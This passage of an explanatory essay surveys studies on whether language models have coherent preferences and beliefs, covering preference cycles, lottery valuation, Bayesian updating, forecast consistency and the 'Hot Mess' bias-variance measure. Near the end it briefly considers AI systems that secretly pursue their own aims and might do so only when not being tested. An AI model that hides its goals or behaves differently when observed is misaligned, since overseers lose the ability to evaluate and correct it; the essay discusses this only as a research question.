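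Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated the utility of each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when the "lottery" was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and the "prizes" were individual candidates winning. An agent with no gap on any lottery would satisfy the independence axiom, so this is indirect evidence that more capable models come closer to satisfying it.

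Larger models may, however, be less consistent in their choices over time. When the models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, a hyperbolic curve fit the larger models' choices better than the smaller ones', and an exponential curve fit them worse. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a payment by 1 + n if it is n months away. It takes $1,000 now over $1,500 next month, but if the two payments are 12 and 13 months away, it plans to wait for the $1,500. If it uses the same curve a year later, it takes the $1,000 instead. The study didn't test whether models change their minds like this.

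The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now far behind the best.

### Making an option better

A utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may fail on new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by strengthening or weakening one feature of an event. For example, a model that prefers cleaning up a polluted river to receiving a parrot should also prefer a more thorough clean-up to the parrot.

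The test used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an event ordered from worst to best. The models compared every version with 30 unrelated events, 20 times each. Each ladder and unrelated event give a series of seven rates, which show how often a model chose each version over the unrelated event. The series passes if the rate never falls as the version improves. The table shows the percentage of series that passed for six models, with and without reasoning (writing out some working before answering).

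| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The three GPT-5.4 models are in order of size. With reasoning, the smallest scored higher than the largest did without it, and the middle one scored highest in both columns. Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and weaker model, scored 60.0 without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that small models may become more coherent when developers train them to imitate larger ones, but they haven't tested this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

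When the models compared two versions of the same event directly, they chose the one intended to be better about 97% of the time. The contradictions appeared only when they compared each version with something else.

A series that rises from 10% to 90% fails the test if it dips from 50% to 48% along the way, but a series that stays flat passes. A model can therefore score well by ignoring the improvements. Opus 4.6's average choice rate hardly changed from the worst version to the best, which may partly explain its high score. Reasoning made clear upward trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, even though more of their series passed. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models that make the same choice whichever version they see.

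### One noisy ranking or several

Some contradictions could be random errors around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit.

If a model has a single ranking of A above B above C, and the same amount of noise affects every item, it should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. If those two rates are 70% and 80%, for example, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than chance could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive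 rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent. The company board whose majority votes formed a cycle shows how this could work. If a model answered each question by picking one of the three members at random and following that member's ranking, it would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. But larger models didn't always need fewer rankings. Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger models, needed one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

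These results conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to. The rule about choice rates assumes equal noise, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between events. With unequal noise, a model with one ranking could choose A over B almost always but A over C only slightly more than half the time, if its valuation of C varied a lot. Unequal noise can't explain a cycle like the athlete's, though. The choice of items also matters, because a list that includes both parrots and legal rights for AI contains many easy comparisons, while choices among 50 jokes are more likely to be inconsistent.

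### Gambles and the independence axiom

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama models gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people's preferences. One choice was between a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Across 60,000 choices and hundreds of statistical tests, they found substantial evidence of intransitivity only 11 times, always in versions trained for conversation. But their definitions of transitivity allow for random variation, so a model that always chose between the two gambles with equal probability would also satisfy them.

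*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four VNM axioms. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. The overall score combines the four axioms, so a model can score well overall but poorly on independence.

Tak and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When it used reasoning, it nearly always chose the gamble with the higher average payoff and, unlike the rhesus monkeys, weighted probabilities almost correctly. An agent that did this perfectly would satisfy the independence axiom. But the questions stated every probability and payoff, so the model only had to multiply and compare.

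The model's choices also depended on the prompt. When told to feel mild fear, it never gambled, though such instructions only slightly reduced its compliance with the axioms. A model's answers can therefore be nearly consistent within one context and still conflict with its answers in another.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models had to answer immediately, with a single label. Their choices satisfied transitivity and continuity perfectly or almost perfectly, and they rejected investments with lower returns and higher risk. But changing an option's position in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it. Adding a clearly worse third investment could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other, as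 a third food did with jays. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, not the VNM independence axiom. The extra option usually left the models' rankings unchanged and affected their choices only when two options were almost equally attractive.

### Preferences that don't motivate

An agent with a utility function should be willing to act to get what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models are. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices on topics such as government policies and saving the lives of different animals. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

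Each model then entered writing competitions with an essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

The writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could write better, because text written after a direct appeal to make a strong effort won 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Attaching a harmful outcome to success made the writing worse than attaching no outcome.

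A model may have treated the sponsor as fictional and so had no reason to try harder, but the effect of harmful outcomes shows that imaginary consequences can still influence its writing. The simplest reading is that the fitted utilities describe how models answer one kind of question and don't guide everything they do.

Mazeika and colleagues did find that fitted utilities partly predicted models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still making a choice, whereas Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect on the models' work.

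### Updating on evidence

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models update their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. For example, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and the same sentence about Shakespeare, before and after adding "I prefer reading social observers" in front. They also measured the probability the model assigned to the remark about social observers given each favourite author.

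Bayes' rule connects these numbers. If the remark is four times as probable from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader, hearing it should multiply the odds of Austen by four. Imran and colleagues calculated the correlation, on a logarithmic scale, between the changes the rule required and the changes the models made. This correlation rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Across five model families, it was itself correlated with the logarithm of model size, with a coefficient of 0.906.

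A model can score high if the changes rise and fall together, even if they are the wrong size. Every model changed its probabilities too little. At the average rate for the largest Qwen model, evidence that should quadruple the odds would only roughly double them. The study also tested no models above 15 billion parameters and none that developers had trained further to follow instructions, so it provides little evidence about today's strongest systems.

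In an earlier study, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian updating between GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the study's measure penalized models for confident predictions. If so, whether updating appears to improve with capability depends partly on how researchers score it.

Conditioning also implies that a Bayesian can't expect its own probability to move in a known direction, because it should already have made that change. Researchers can test this without outside evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, seeing its earlier answers each time. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers first showed it five answers it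 had given in separate sessions.

A bettor who knew the direction of the drift could have profited from it, as with Yudkowsky's program for judging mathematical statements. Here coherence improved within a single conversation, with no change in the model's size or training. But stable averages are only one requirement of Bayesian updating.

### Probabilities that fit together

Even superhuman skill doesn't guarantee consistent judgments. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr also tested a chess program that plays better than any human and found that it sometimes gave opposite evaluations to positions that were equivalent under the rules. For example, reflecting a board from left to right doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. The program can still beat people in nearly every game because they can't find or exploit most of these errors.

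Language models that forecast better tend to be more consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasts from models including GPT-4o and o1-preview followed ten rules of probability. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities, but weak for other rules.

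Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the profit a bettor could make from them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program used, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. Consistency and accuracy may go together mainly because a better understanding of events improves both.

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models by arbitrage profit, the largest sure gain per unit staked from betting against a model's answers. They asked each model 14 questions about a stock's return the next day, each in a separate session, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit was 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would on average require changing at least one probability by about 0.2.

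The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, but the less coherent models tended to have larger errors (rank correlation 0.91). General capability predicted coherence less well than accuracy did. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are far more capable overall. The ranking does not include the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

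Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B and found that its forecasts became less coherent when more of the questions were logically linked. For instance, the probability that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so alongside each of stock B's four possible moves that day. With the number of questions held constant, including a complete set of questions linked in this way raised the profit by about 0.001. Similar links between two days raised it by 0.002, as much as the average profit on the simpler questions.

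Irrelevant remarks also made the forecasts less coherent, such as a mention that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. Some other remarks multiplied the profit about tenfold. One of the worst was "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Such a remark could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards the same number. For example, if a model would otherwise give an event 0.6 and its opposite 0.4, but moves each answer halfway towards 0.7, the answers become 0.65 and 0.55, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

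When the researchers asked all 14 questions at once, the incoherence nearly disappeared. The model could make its answers agree when it could see them together. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of them were identical every time.

### Mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something else that they called incoherence. They followed up Sohl-Dickstein's survey, in which people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent, by asking models the same questions many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

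Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has the same error, all of it from variance. The measure is variance divided by total error, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

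The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because even among answers to the same science question, variance made up a larger share of the error in the half with longer reasoning, while accuracy was similar. Long reasoning may be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model may reason for longer when it is undecided. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, variance's share of the error fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

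Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions, but the share stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Separately, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As model size increased, the models ended closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

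Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when both bias and variance fall. For example, if squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, but variance's share rises from 40% to 67%.

The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that an agent can have a goal even if most of its error comes from variance. An archer whose arrows land evenly around the bullseye has no bias, so all her error is variance, but she is still aiming at the bullseye. A model could also pursue a goal very effectively, with tiny errors, and still have a variance share close to 1. The essay also points out that in the Gemma 3 family, the share of error from variance fell with model size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

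One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligent AI. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein rejected the criticism that the study ignored AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims. Such a system would consistently produce an outcome that its makers didn't want, which the study would measure as bias, but only if the system pursued its aims during the test.

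The objection to the original name is right. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts hardly varied when the researchers repeated a question, yet a bettor could still profit from them. The archer's shots vary, but they don't suggest that her preferences conflict. Hägele and colleagues' results show that larger models don't always make more consistent mistakes, but they are therefore weak evidence about whether capable models have VNM preferences or Bayesian beliefs.

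### Which kinds of coherence rise with capability

| Kind of coherence | Relation to capability |
|---|---|
| Few preference cycles among very different events | Rises with size |
| Valuing simple lotteries by their expected utility | Rises with size; reasoning also helps |
| Keeping preferences in order as an option improves | No clear rise with size; reasoning usually helps |
| Ignoring an option's position and inferior alternatives | Still imperfect in models that are otherwise consistent |
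| Working harder for preferred outcomes | Absent in all seven models tested |
| Changing beliefs in line with Bayes' rule | Rises with size up to 15 billion parameters, but the changes remain too small |
| Giving probabilities that fit together | Rises with forecasting accuracy; less clearly with general capability |
| Making the same mistakes each time | Often rises with size on easy questions, but not reliably on hard ones |

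Some of the best evidence that computation matters comes from testing the same model with and without reasoning. GPT-5.4-Nano more than doubled its score on the ladders when it could write out its working. Comparisons between large and small models are harder to interpret, because developers may also train them differently.

The subject of the question can matter more than either. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed the ladder test 90% of the time when the events concerned life and species, but only 10% when they concerned religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from, which would make them least consistent on the subjects that divide people most. If so, a model could become much more capable and still contradict itself about religion, unless its training pushed it toward one view.
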